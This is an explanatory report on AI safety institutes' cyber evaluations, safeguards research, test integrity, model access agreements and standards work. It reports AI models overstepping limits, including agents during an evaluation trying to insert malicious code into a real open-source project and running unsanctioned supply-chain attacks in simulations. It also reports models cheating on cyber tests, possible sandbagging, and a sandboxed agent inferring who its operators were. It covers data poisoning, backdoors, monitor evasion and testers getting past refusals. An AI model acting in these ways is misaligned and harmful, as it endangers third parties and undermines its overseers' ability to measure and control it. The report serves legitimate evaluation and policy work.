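UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of the institute's evaluations. Models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and about half by 2025, according to the news site DIGIT. In 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. Models could also complete hour-long software engineering tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% two years earlier. In chemistry and biology, AISI found that models did better than experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions and troubleshooting laboratory work.

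UK AISI's estimate of how fast AI's cyber capabilities were growing was out of date within months. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reported that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026, UK AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The change raised the implied growth in task length over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. In April, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded the new trend as well.

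UK AISI based its February figure of 4.7 months on a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Its later work showed that such limits affect how fast the frontier seems to move, so the figure is less exact than it looks. The direction of the trend is much more certain. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute noted that models from two companies had now made the jump, so it was not peculiar to one model family.

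### How far open-weight models are behind

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. The researchers tested models on 70 of the narrow tasks, so that they could compare the results with older ones. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The researchers also ran models on The Last Ones ten times each, with up to 100 million tokens per run. For each open model, they then looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

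| Open-weight model | Closest match on narrow tasks | Result on The Last Ones | Estimated cost of a 100-million-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | $1.19 |

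The headline range for the lag fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the practice network, DeepSeek's model did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the cyber frontier, so it was more than seven months behind the frontier there. AISI treats results from practice networks as weaker evidence than results from tasks, because it has far fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks a particular cyber skill or is bad at long projects.

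It is less certain that the gap has narrowed than how large it is now. The earlier estimate of a six- to ten-month lag comes from internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, which UK AISI hasn't published in the same detail. The newer estimate depends on only two models. The researchers may also have slightly underestimated the open models because they made no special effort to improve their performance, in which case the true gap is even smaller.

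The same run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either of the two Claude Opus models, against $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. An attacker could run the weaker DeepSeek model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. UK AISI also met few obstacles from the DeepSeek model's safeguards. The model refused some tasks, but not consistently, and the refusals did not stop the testers for long.

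### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its tasks, set out on the NIST page of the same name, include assessing the abilities of American and foreign systems and the state of international competition. Much of its published testing therefore concerns Chinese open-weight models. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 covered the model's capabilities, security and safeguards, and compared it with earlier leading models from the United States and China. CAISI used the developer's test results as well as its own.

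In the summer of 2026 CAISI and UK AISI jointly evaluated another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3. CAISI reported a score of 32%, higher than GLM-5.2's, on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets through the stages of developing a working attack. The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, where it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and an average of 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Reaching step 17 takes less than half the total effort, because the later steps are longer and need more specialised knowledge.

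Kimi K3, an open model, sometimes completed the range, which a closed model had first done only in April. TechInformed reports that the institutes concluded Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly protected company network by itself once someone had given it the order and initial access. Closed models were still far more reliable, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of their ten attempts. But defenders did not get a long delay between the first closed model to complete the range and the first open one.

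The two institutes can reach different figures for the same model. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that in April 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models overall. UK AISI found a lag of five months on its narrow cyber tasks. These results are compatible because CAISI combined several areas of ability into one measure, and a model can be further behind in some areas than in others. An official who wants to know how long hospitals have to improve their cyber defences should use the cyber figure.

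CAISI has a duty to represent American interests abroad, so foreign developers have a reason to doubt its judgement of their models. Joint work with another institute helps reduce that doubt because a second team has also seen the data.

### Zero Energy

By the spring of 2026, UK AISI needed a harder range because Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones. Other models later did the same. The Last Ones is a seriously limited guide to real attacks because its designers put a vulnerable path into the network for models to find, and it has no active defenders or penalty for setting off alarms.

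The institute and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing a successor, Zero Energy, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The new network has stronger security controls and follows many of the practices that experts recommend to companies. It has no deliberate way in, so a model has to find a weakness that the designers left unintentionally.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, contains the result. Both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the numbers from the institute's technical report:

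| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

One of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took only 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its ranges before. If the runs are independent, twelve successes in twelve runs rule out a true success rate below about 78%, with 95% confidence, but they don't prove that the model always succeeds.

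The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November with its cyber safeguards switched off, so a member of the public would not get the same help from the released model. The test measured what the model could do for someone who had removed or got past them. The result also gives outside support to OpenAI's own judgement that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, the company's name for a level of serious danger. The NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

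Henry de Zoete, the head of UK AISI, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." When every run succeeds, a test can distinguish between models only by how much time and money each needs. If an institute spends five months on a range and models solve it the first time it is used, the institute will have to build the next one before it knows it needs it. UK AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' models.

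### Safeguards, alignment and control

Britain's AI Security Institute also studies safeguards. Open-weight models are the hardest to safeguard because a developer can't monitor or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. One approach is to filter dangerous material out of the data used for a model's initial training. In October 2026 the institute reported tests of this approach on open-weight protein models. The filtering worked and left other abilities largely intact, but it may not survive fine-tuning, which is further training that anyone with the weights can do, so relying on filtering alone would be risky.

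Other projects study how models learn bad behaviour. Working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, UK AISI found that data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training text, may be easier than researchers had believed.

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably behave as their developers and users intend. UK AISI does some of this research and funds more through the Alignment Project, which announced its first 60 grants in February 2026. By then, the project's total funding, including contributions from partner organisations, had reached £27 million. The institute has also tested whether recent frontier models would sabotage AI safety research if assigned to it.

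Control research studies how to keep an AI system from doing harm even if alignment fails and the system's goals are somewhat wrong, for example by having a second system monitor it. UK AISI released ControlArena, a software library for control experiments, in October 2025. A team at the institute also attacks the monitors that frontier companies use internally, to see what the monitors miss.

CAISI's research agenda focuses more on security. It includes searching foreign systems for covert behaviour, such as backdoors, which are hidden features that let somebody change a model's behaviour with a secret trigger.

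### What a public body adds to company research

AI companies do all these kinds of research too, usually with more money and always with better access to their own models. An institute can repeat their tests, which has some value because the companies are selling the models they test. It can also compare models from rival companies. UK AISI can give the same tasks to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and it has records going back to 2023. A company has less interest than an institute in publishing a fair comparison with its competitors.

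Security agencies can also tell an institute whether a test resembles what they see in practice, as the NCSC's review of Zero Energy shows. A public body can fund work whose benefits a company can't keep to itself, such as free testing software or research on safeguards for open models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the aim was to build the scientific capability in government "to understand these systems as they evolve, not after the fact".

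The advantage shrinks when companies control what the institute sees. In the GPT-5.5 case, for example, UK AISI found the weakness but could not check the final fix.

### Tests of a model in isolation

The Ada Lovelace Institute complains that testing a model alone reveals little about its effects in a workplace. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, makes a similar point about cyber attacks in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). It argues that evaluating models in isolation understates the risk, which depends on the model together with its tools, the software that runs it and the freedom its users give it. Booz Allen sells cyber services to governments and so gains from alarm about attacks, but the technical point is sound, because a model that fails at a task as a chatbot can succeed at it as an agent.

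Isolated tests can also overstate a risk. A model that successfully attacks a test network with no defenders might set off an alarm within minutes in a real company.

The institutes have responded partly by making their tests more realistic. UK AISI moved from questions to tasks, then to ranges, and then to a range without a planted weakness. It also studies how people use AI. To find out what tasks AI agents perform, it has analysed 177,000 tools that they can use. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that people increasingly entrust agents with high-stakes jobs such as transferring assets. NIST has reviewed the methods for monitoring AI systems after their release and the difficulties with those methods.

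This is a fairly good answer for cyber attacks. It is much weaker for discrimination in hiring or bad advice in a clinic, where the harm depends on the people and procedures around the model, which a cyber range can't reproduce. An institute whose mandate includes such harms would have to run studies in workplaces, probably with the relevant regulator.

### Gaming the tests

A developer can improve a model's score by training it on the test questions or similar ones, and the model may then do worse on real work than its score suggests. New tests reduce this problem, since no developer could have trained a model on Zero Energy, for example, before UK AISI first used it. Keeping tests unseen conflicts with the institute's support for open research, because developers as well as universities can use the tests it shares through Inspect Evals. An institute can publish its software and older tasks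 and keep its newest tasks private, but outsiders then have to take more of its results on trust.

Models can also distort a result without their developers' help by cheating, which means getting credit for a task in a way the designers did not intend, such as finding the answer somewhere instead of working it out. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. CAISI has published research on the same problem. Because cheating can inflate scores and poor elicitation can lower them, evaluators have to check both successes and failures.

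Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to detect because the transcript may look like a genuine failure. UK AISI has compared ten methods of detecting it. A model must recognise that it is being tested before it can deliberately underperform on the test, and an experiment by the institute in April 2026 produced some worrying evidence on this. The institute put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, into a sandbox on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

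The institutes' main defence against models cheating on tests is to read transcripts closely, and UK AISI has built tools that help review large numbers of them. This works when cheating leaves a trace, but there is no equally good defence against sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Governments therefore have another reason not to treat a low score as proof that a model is safe.

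### Tests that cause harm

To reveal a model's full ability, testers remove its safeguards, give it tools and ask it to attack something, which also makes the test more dangerous. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that models had acted outside the limits of a routine cyber evaluation, in which they had internet access and their filters against cyber misuse were off. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were responsible for them. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

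Many programs reuse code from open-source projects, so malicious code added to one project can spread to people who have never heard of that project, in what is called a supply-chain attack. The institute described the agents' behaviour as sustained and directed at real people and organisations, which is much more serious than an accidental connection to the wrong computer.

UK AISI treated the incident as both a failure of containment and a research finding about the models. It built simulations of similar situations and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in them more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In October it described changes to the security of its testing environment, acknowledged that work remained, and published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. NIST has since issued its own practices for preparing for incidents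 during training and evaluation.

There had been earlier warnings. In March 2026 UK AISI had released SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of the environments meant to contain them. But an agent with an open internet connection doesn't need to break out. An institute can give a model copies of the websites and software it needs, though this makes the test less realistic, and use the live internet only for tests that can't work without it. During those tests, someone should watch the agent's actions as they happen and be able to stop it. The institute should also agree in advance whom to notify if an agent reaches a real system, since the system's owner won't have consented to the test.

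## Non-technical research, guidance and standards

Institutes study how people respond to AI, work out how to argue from evidence to a decision, and review what other scientists have found. This work helps officials decide how to act on test results. If a test shows that a model can break into a practice network, for example, officials still need to know how many people would use the model that way, whether the developer's other defences make up for the weakness, and what a careful company should do next. Institutes share what they learn as guidance and occasionally help turn it into formal standards.

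### An experiment on political persuasion

UK AISI's study *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, measured how talking with AI models changed people's political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models, and then rated the statements again. For each conversation, the researchers told the model which side to argue on one of 707 issues and randomly assigned it one of eight persuasion strategies. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation, so the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards is the effect of talking to the model.

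A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The researchers also compared ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training | 3.50 |
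| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Information about the person | 0.43 |

Officials can draw advice from these figures that they could not get from a capability score. A rule that covered only the largest models would miss small ones adapted for persuasion. A small open model became at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o when the second model picked its replies. Limiting the use of personal data would remove only a small part of the effect, though it may be worthwhile for other reasons.

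The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and those claims were often less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of the persuasion and not its cause, because a model told to invent information did not become significantly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model with every advantage would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

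The study measured these effects in people who had agreed to take a paid survey, whereas a political campaign would first have to get voters to spend nine minutes talking to its chatbot. The most advanced models in the study date from the first half of 2025, so the effect sizes may have changed.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and railways. An AI developer who writes one has to explain why its test results justify a release.

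Suppose a developer wants to offer a model as an online service. Its main claim is that the service will not enable an unskilled criminal to break into a small company's network. It gives three reasons, each with some evidence and a gap:

- **The model can't complete the attack.** With its safeguards off, it failed in all ten runs on a practice network. But ten failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, and a criminal might give the model a larger budget.
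- **The safeguards would block the request.** Testers spent 40 hours looking for a general way round them and found none. Criminals will have months.
- **The developer would notice the criminal.** Its staff caught 18 of 20 test accounts that behaved suspiciously. But they knew that an exercise was under way.

The reasons may also depend on one another. Suppose the safeguards and the monitoring each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both fail together one time in a hundred. But a criminal who disguises a request well enough to get past the safeguards may also fool the monitoring staff, so both could fail together as often as one time in ten. The developer tested each defence separately, so its evidence can't show which figure is closer to the true rate.

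An institute can use the gaps to choose its next tests. Here it would rerun the attack with a larger budget, then test both defences together. It should also write the strongest case against release that the same evidence supports, because a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to leave out awkward results. Even a sound safety case covers only the harm it was written to address, so this one would provide no evidence about biological weapons.

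CAISI's list of open questions in AI measurement includes how practitioners should interpret and act on results from benchmarks, field studies and other evaluations. A safety case shows where the developer has relied on judgement, but it does not resolve that question.

### Reviewing the science for many governments

The International AI Safety Report pools the work of reviewing research on AI risks, which is too much for any single institute. Experts from many countries, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, assess the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can reduce them. The report does not recommend policies. It came out of the Bletchley summit, and UK AISI provided the secretariat for the first full edition, published in January 2025.

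Araujo and colleagues count this kind of consensus-building as part of the institutes' work on cooperation. It gives ministers evidence that doesn't come only from their own staff. For example, Peter Kyle could cite the report's warning when he kept loss of control within the British institute's scope. A small country without a testing team can use the same report.

However, a review takes time to write and can only cover existing research, so an official facing an urgent decision also needs recent test results.

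### The American guidelines on misuse

Guidance sets out what a careful organisation should do. The US institute's main attempt at this was NIST AI 800-1, a set of voluntary guidelines on the misuse of dual-use foundation models, which are general models that could also help someone cause serious harm.

The institute published the first draft in July 2024 and took comments until September. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, an American trade group, called the draft an important first step and praised the institute for being clear about the difficulties. It is hard to predict how a model will perform at a larger scale or how much harm a measured ability could cause. Methods for testing safeguards were immature, and developers had difficulty profiling the people who might misuse a model.

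The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of president. According to *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, the draft had more advice for the other organisations in the AI supply chain and more detail on when to take each step during a model's life. The center still wanted five changes, including one to the treatment of risk thresholds.

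The comment period closed on 15 March 2025. In December of that year, Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still gave the status as "processing consultation". A year later, NIST's list of the centre's news did not include a final version. A company that wants to follow the guidelines is therefore still working from a draft written under the previous administration.

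Since then, NIST has published more guidance on measuring AI than on managing its risks. In early 2026 it took comments on a draft about automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a program can run and score. Its draft on uplift studies followed in November. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a third draft, which gives organisations a four-stage method for designing evaluations around their own goals.

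This fits Howard Lutnick's 2025 instruction to develop best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems. Guidance on measurement is also easier for a non-regulator to defend, since it does not tell a company when to delay a release. But a company that has measured a risk well must still decide how much risk is too much, and the institute tried to help with that decision in its misuse guidelines.

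### Japan's guides and its crosswalk

Japan's institute has published guides on which aspects of safety to evaluate and how to red-team a system, which means attacking it to find its weaknesses. Araujo and colleagues call Japan's approach to standards light-touch because the institute develops common procedures and leaves it to companies to adopt them.

Its comparison of Japan's business guidelines with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a crosswalk, a document that matches each item in one set of rules with the nearest item in another. A Japanese company that already follows the guidelines can use it to see which parts of the American framework it has covered, and concentrate on the rest. A crosswalk takes little work to produce, and neither government has to change its rules. But a match shows only that both documents deal with the same subject, and one might call for a written policy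 and the other for a test.

A crosswalk also goes out of date when either document changes. NIST (2026) says its tasks include revising the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Japan's institute counts fairness as part of AI safety, so some Japanese items could lose their closest American match.

### Three routes to an international standard

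The most active body setting formal AI standards is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It works by consensus, and industry strongly influences it. Each country has one official representative, usually its national standards body, so an institute can take part only by advising that body or by getting one of its experts nominated to a working group. The standards are voluntary but can become binding if a law refers to them.

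*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) compares three ways for the institutes to contribute and rates each on how quickly it could respond to new developments, how widely people would accept the results, and how much technical expertise it would have.

| Who takes part | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
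| The ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration in 2024 | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The members of the ISO/IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of how models work inside |

The Seoul group could move quickly because it has few members with similar values. Countries outside it, especially China, might reject its standards, and most of the institutes would need wider mandates and more staff. An agreement between the United States and China would cover the two largest AI powers, but it would need strong political support and would leave out most of the world. The ISO/IEC committee had 39 participating members in August 2024, including Brazil and India, but it usually revises its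 standards only every five years.

Fort rates the committee's expertise as low because most of its members are general standards organisations without deep knowledge of AI. Her third model would reduce this weakness by bringing in the institutes as advisers to those members. The committee's slow procedures would be harder to fix. She suggests using all three routes, with the Seoul group developing a standard first and later submitting it to the committee.

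The institutes have since come closest to the first model. CAISI hosted members of the Network in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss automated evaluations, and the Network then published a list of key practices and open questions. This is much more modest than the common safety thresholds Fort had in mind.

The second model has become less likely. CAISI says its work in the Network aims partly to counter authoritarian influence. Its duties, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include working to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". Chinese officials have little reason to see a partner with that goal as neutral, and other countries in the Network may wonder whose interests a joint standard would serve.

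NIST is trying to speed up formal standard-setting with "zero drafts", early texts that standards bodies can start from. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is a zero draft on the information that organisations publish about their AI systems. Starting with a full text saves a committee some time, though its members still have to agree on it.

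Even agreeing on terms has become harder. Fort thinks the ISO/IEC committee is well suited to setting terminology standards, because other standards depend on them. But Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The word usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, but in American guidance it now also covers ordinary AI products, so foreign readers will have to check which meaning applies.

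### When guidance comes before the science

Critics can object that guidance written too early makes weak methods permanent. Companies build their procedures around it, auditors learn to check against it, and a law may refer to it. Replacing a weak method then costs money, even if everyone knows it is weak.

NIST's own documents support the concern. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledged that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". CAISI's open questions include how to tell whether a model saw the test questions during training and when one AI system can reliably grade another, and a standard that settled either question now might get it wrong.

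Rapid AI progress makes a mistake in a standard more harmful. If UK AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks somehow held for five years, the usual time between revisions of an ISO standard, the tasks that models can complete would become nearly 7,000 times longer. A standard with a fixed set of tasks would be useless long before its first revision, and one with a fixed token budget would be little better, since UK AISI has shown that larger budgets change the results.

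But waiting has a drawback too, because without guidance each tester chooses its own method and nobody can compare the results. Some methods are also older than the AI systems that researchers apply them to. Medicine and economics have used randomised trials for decades, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adapts those fields' rules to uplift studies. It starts from an established framework of four kinds of validity, which require sound statistics, a fair comparison, a measure of the right thing, and results that apply beyond the people in the study. The paper then adds a fifth principle, which includes transparency and repeatability.

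Applying those rules to AI is still difficult. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners and found problems at every stage of such studies. They also found solutions, including shared task libraries and evaluation software with numbered versions. Version numbers let testers improve a method without losing track of which results they can compare.

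The objection therefore applies most to standards that fix a particular test or pass mark, and much less to rules for reporting. If testers report the model version, the token budget, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on, those details will remain useful when a better test replaces the old one. Guidance on how to design an evaluation can also stay useful longer than a list of tasks.

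Publishing a draft for comment lets outsiders correct it before companies depend on it. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), for example, researchers gave NIST their findings on the reliability of AI agents. But a draft may never be finished, as happened with the misuse guidelines. An institute should set a date by which it will finish, revise or withdraw each guide, so that companies know whether to keep following it.

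## Getting access to companies' models

UK AISI and CAISI can download open-weight models without the developer's help. They need that help to test a closed model fully, and they need it before release if the results are to affect what the developer does. No national law in Britain or the United States requires companies to help, so the institutes negotiate. In September 2026, UK AISI found that an understanding with a company is of little use if the company's own government objects.

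### What testers need from a developer

Developers keep training and adjusting a model until shortly before its release. If an institute gets an early version, the developer has time to act on the test results, but the public may receive a model that behaves differently. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that a finding should apply only to the version the evaluators examined and should be reassessed after an update. An institute therefore needs to see a model twice, once early enough to find problems and again after the developer has finished its fixes. UK AISI could not do the second check on GPT-5.5, so it did not establish how well OpenAI's fixes worked.

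Testers also need a version of the model without safeguards. Such a version won't refuse to help with an attack, so the developer has to place a lot of trust in the institute's computers, staff and control of the test. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that models had acted outside the limits of a test, which gave developers good reason to ask about containment before lending such a model again.

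Access also varies in depth. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers use the same names for the levels of access. With black-box access, testers can send requests to the model and read its replies. Grey-box access adds some inside information, such as the design of the safeguards. White-box access includes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so testers can study how the model works internally or train it further.

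Black-box access is enough to show that a model can write a working attack program. It works poorly for finding a backdoor, because the tester would have to guess the secret trigger. It also helps little in detecting sandbagging, since a deliberate failure and a real one can produce the same reply.

An institute needs some information that it can't get from the model itself, including the company's own test results, its records of incidents and the ways its staff use a model before release. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have limited what outside evaluators can learn about models and their effects on society.

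Evaluators also need time. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November 2026. The older GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy, the institute's hardest practice network, so four days is enough for two such runs in a row. An institute with enough computing power can run a dozen at once, but people still have to read the transcripts, and the developer has to repair a fault before anyone can test the fix. According to Kalkar and colleagues, companies have set deadlines so short that outside evaluators struggled to reach confident conclusions.

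### What a developer gains and risks

Developers that cooperate get free work from scarce specialists, who may find a fault before criminals do. Security agencies advise these specialists on real attacks, so the specialists know things the company would have trouble learning elsewhere. An institute's results can also support a developer's own judgement, as UK AISI's tests did for OpenAI's decision to rate its newest models "Critical" for cyber capability. Companies may also hope that cooperating now will postpone stricter rules.

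The US Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says companies that take part in federal testing may work more closely on security with defence and civilian agencies. In return, they may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of attempts to attack it. The research service also warns that government systems holding these details could become targets.

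Models are not safe from theft at the companies either. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that Geoffrey Irving, formerly UK AISI's chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. But every additional copy adds to the risk. An institute can avoid holding a copy by testing the model on the developer's computers, though the developer may then be able to see the institute's private test questions. RUSI recommends that security concerns should not hinder safety-critical evaluations.

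The other drawback for companies is delay. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models on 22 September 2026. In a market this competitive, a company that waits a week for testers may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Voluntary access places this burden on the companies that cooperate most, while a common rule would spread it across all companies.

### What the agreements settle

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, developers voluntarily agreed to have their models tested before deployment. By 2024, members of the House of Commons science committee were concerned about reports that the British institute had been unable to access some of the models, according to Computer Weekly.

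The US AI Safety Institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements provide for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback. Its public outline of the agreements doesn't cover the right to publish or how either side may leave.

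The British government signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI in July 2025. The memoranda cover much more than testing, including the use of AI in public services. The companies agreed to work with UK AISI to understand what models can do and the security risks they pose. However, the memoranda are not legally binding, so they give the institute no enforceable right to access any particular model.

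In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee point out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents or give access to new models before release. It also does not guarantee that anyone will act when the public and company assessments of a model differ.

A government that is drafting its own agreement could settle more in advance:

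| Question | What can go wrong | A possible term |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | The developer calls a powerful new model a minor update | A threshold based on capability, with major updates included |
| How long do testers get? | The model arrives a few days before launch | A minimum number of working days, plus time for a retest |
| Who decides on publication? | The company delays or removes a bad result | The company may request cuts by a deadline, and the institute decides |
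| How does it end? | Access stops and nobody explains why | Written notice, a public statement and the right to publish finished work |
| What if another government objects? | The company follows its home government's wishes | A separate agreement between the two governments |

The term on publication needs particular care. Companies have some good reasons to ask for cuts, since a report might reveal a trade secret or a jailbreak that still works. But a company with an unlimited right to object could hold back a bad result until after the launch, when customers have already built the model into their products. The institute can mark each cut so that readers at least know something is missing.

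### The White House asks companies to hold back models

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

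A senior American official gave Politico two reasons: the government wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and the companies were American. The official said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

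The security reason makes sense for a model that can find unknown flaws in software, since even a few weeks' head start would let agencies repair their systems. It is a weaker reason for excluding UK AISI, which had already tested unreleased American models with strong cyber abilities. Britain's cyber agency could also have used those weeks to protect British systems. The claim of a settled policy is hard to check because the administration has kept its testing framework secret.

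Anthropic had already kept one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from UK AISI. When it announced the model, the company limited access to a group of American organisations and promised to work with the US government to extend it quickly to more partners in the US and abroad. Stan reports that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far, and that it declined to comment to Politico. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute did not have access. Butcher and Kommersant present the restriction as a response to the White House, while Stan reports only that it was in place by the time the request became public.

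The request also affected Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to UK AISI. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, so it did not say whether it had withheld its two models because of the request or had shared anything earlier.

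The companies had reason to take a request seriously even if it had no legal force. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Department of Commerce had used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. A company that refused the White House in September could expect the government might use those powers again.

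### The reversal in October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration no longer objected to American developers giving UK AISI early access to their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Reuters got no immediate comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. Butcher adds that the change followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and also covered Google DeepMind.

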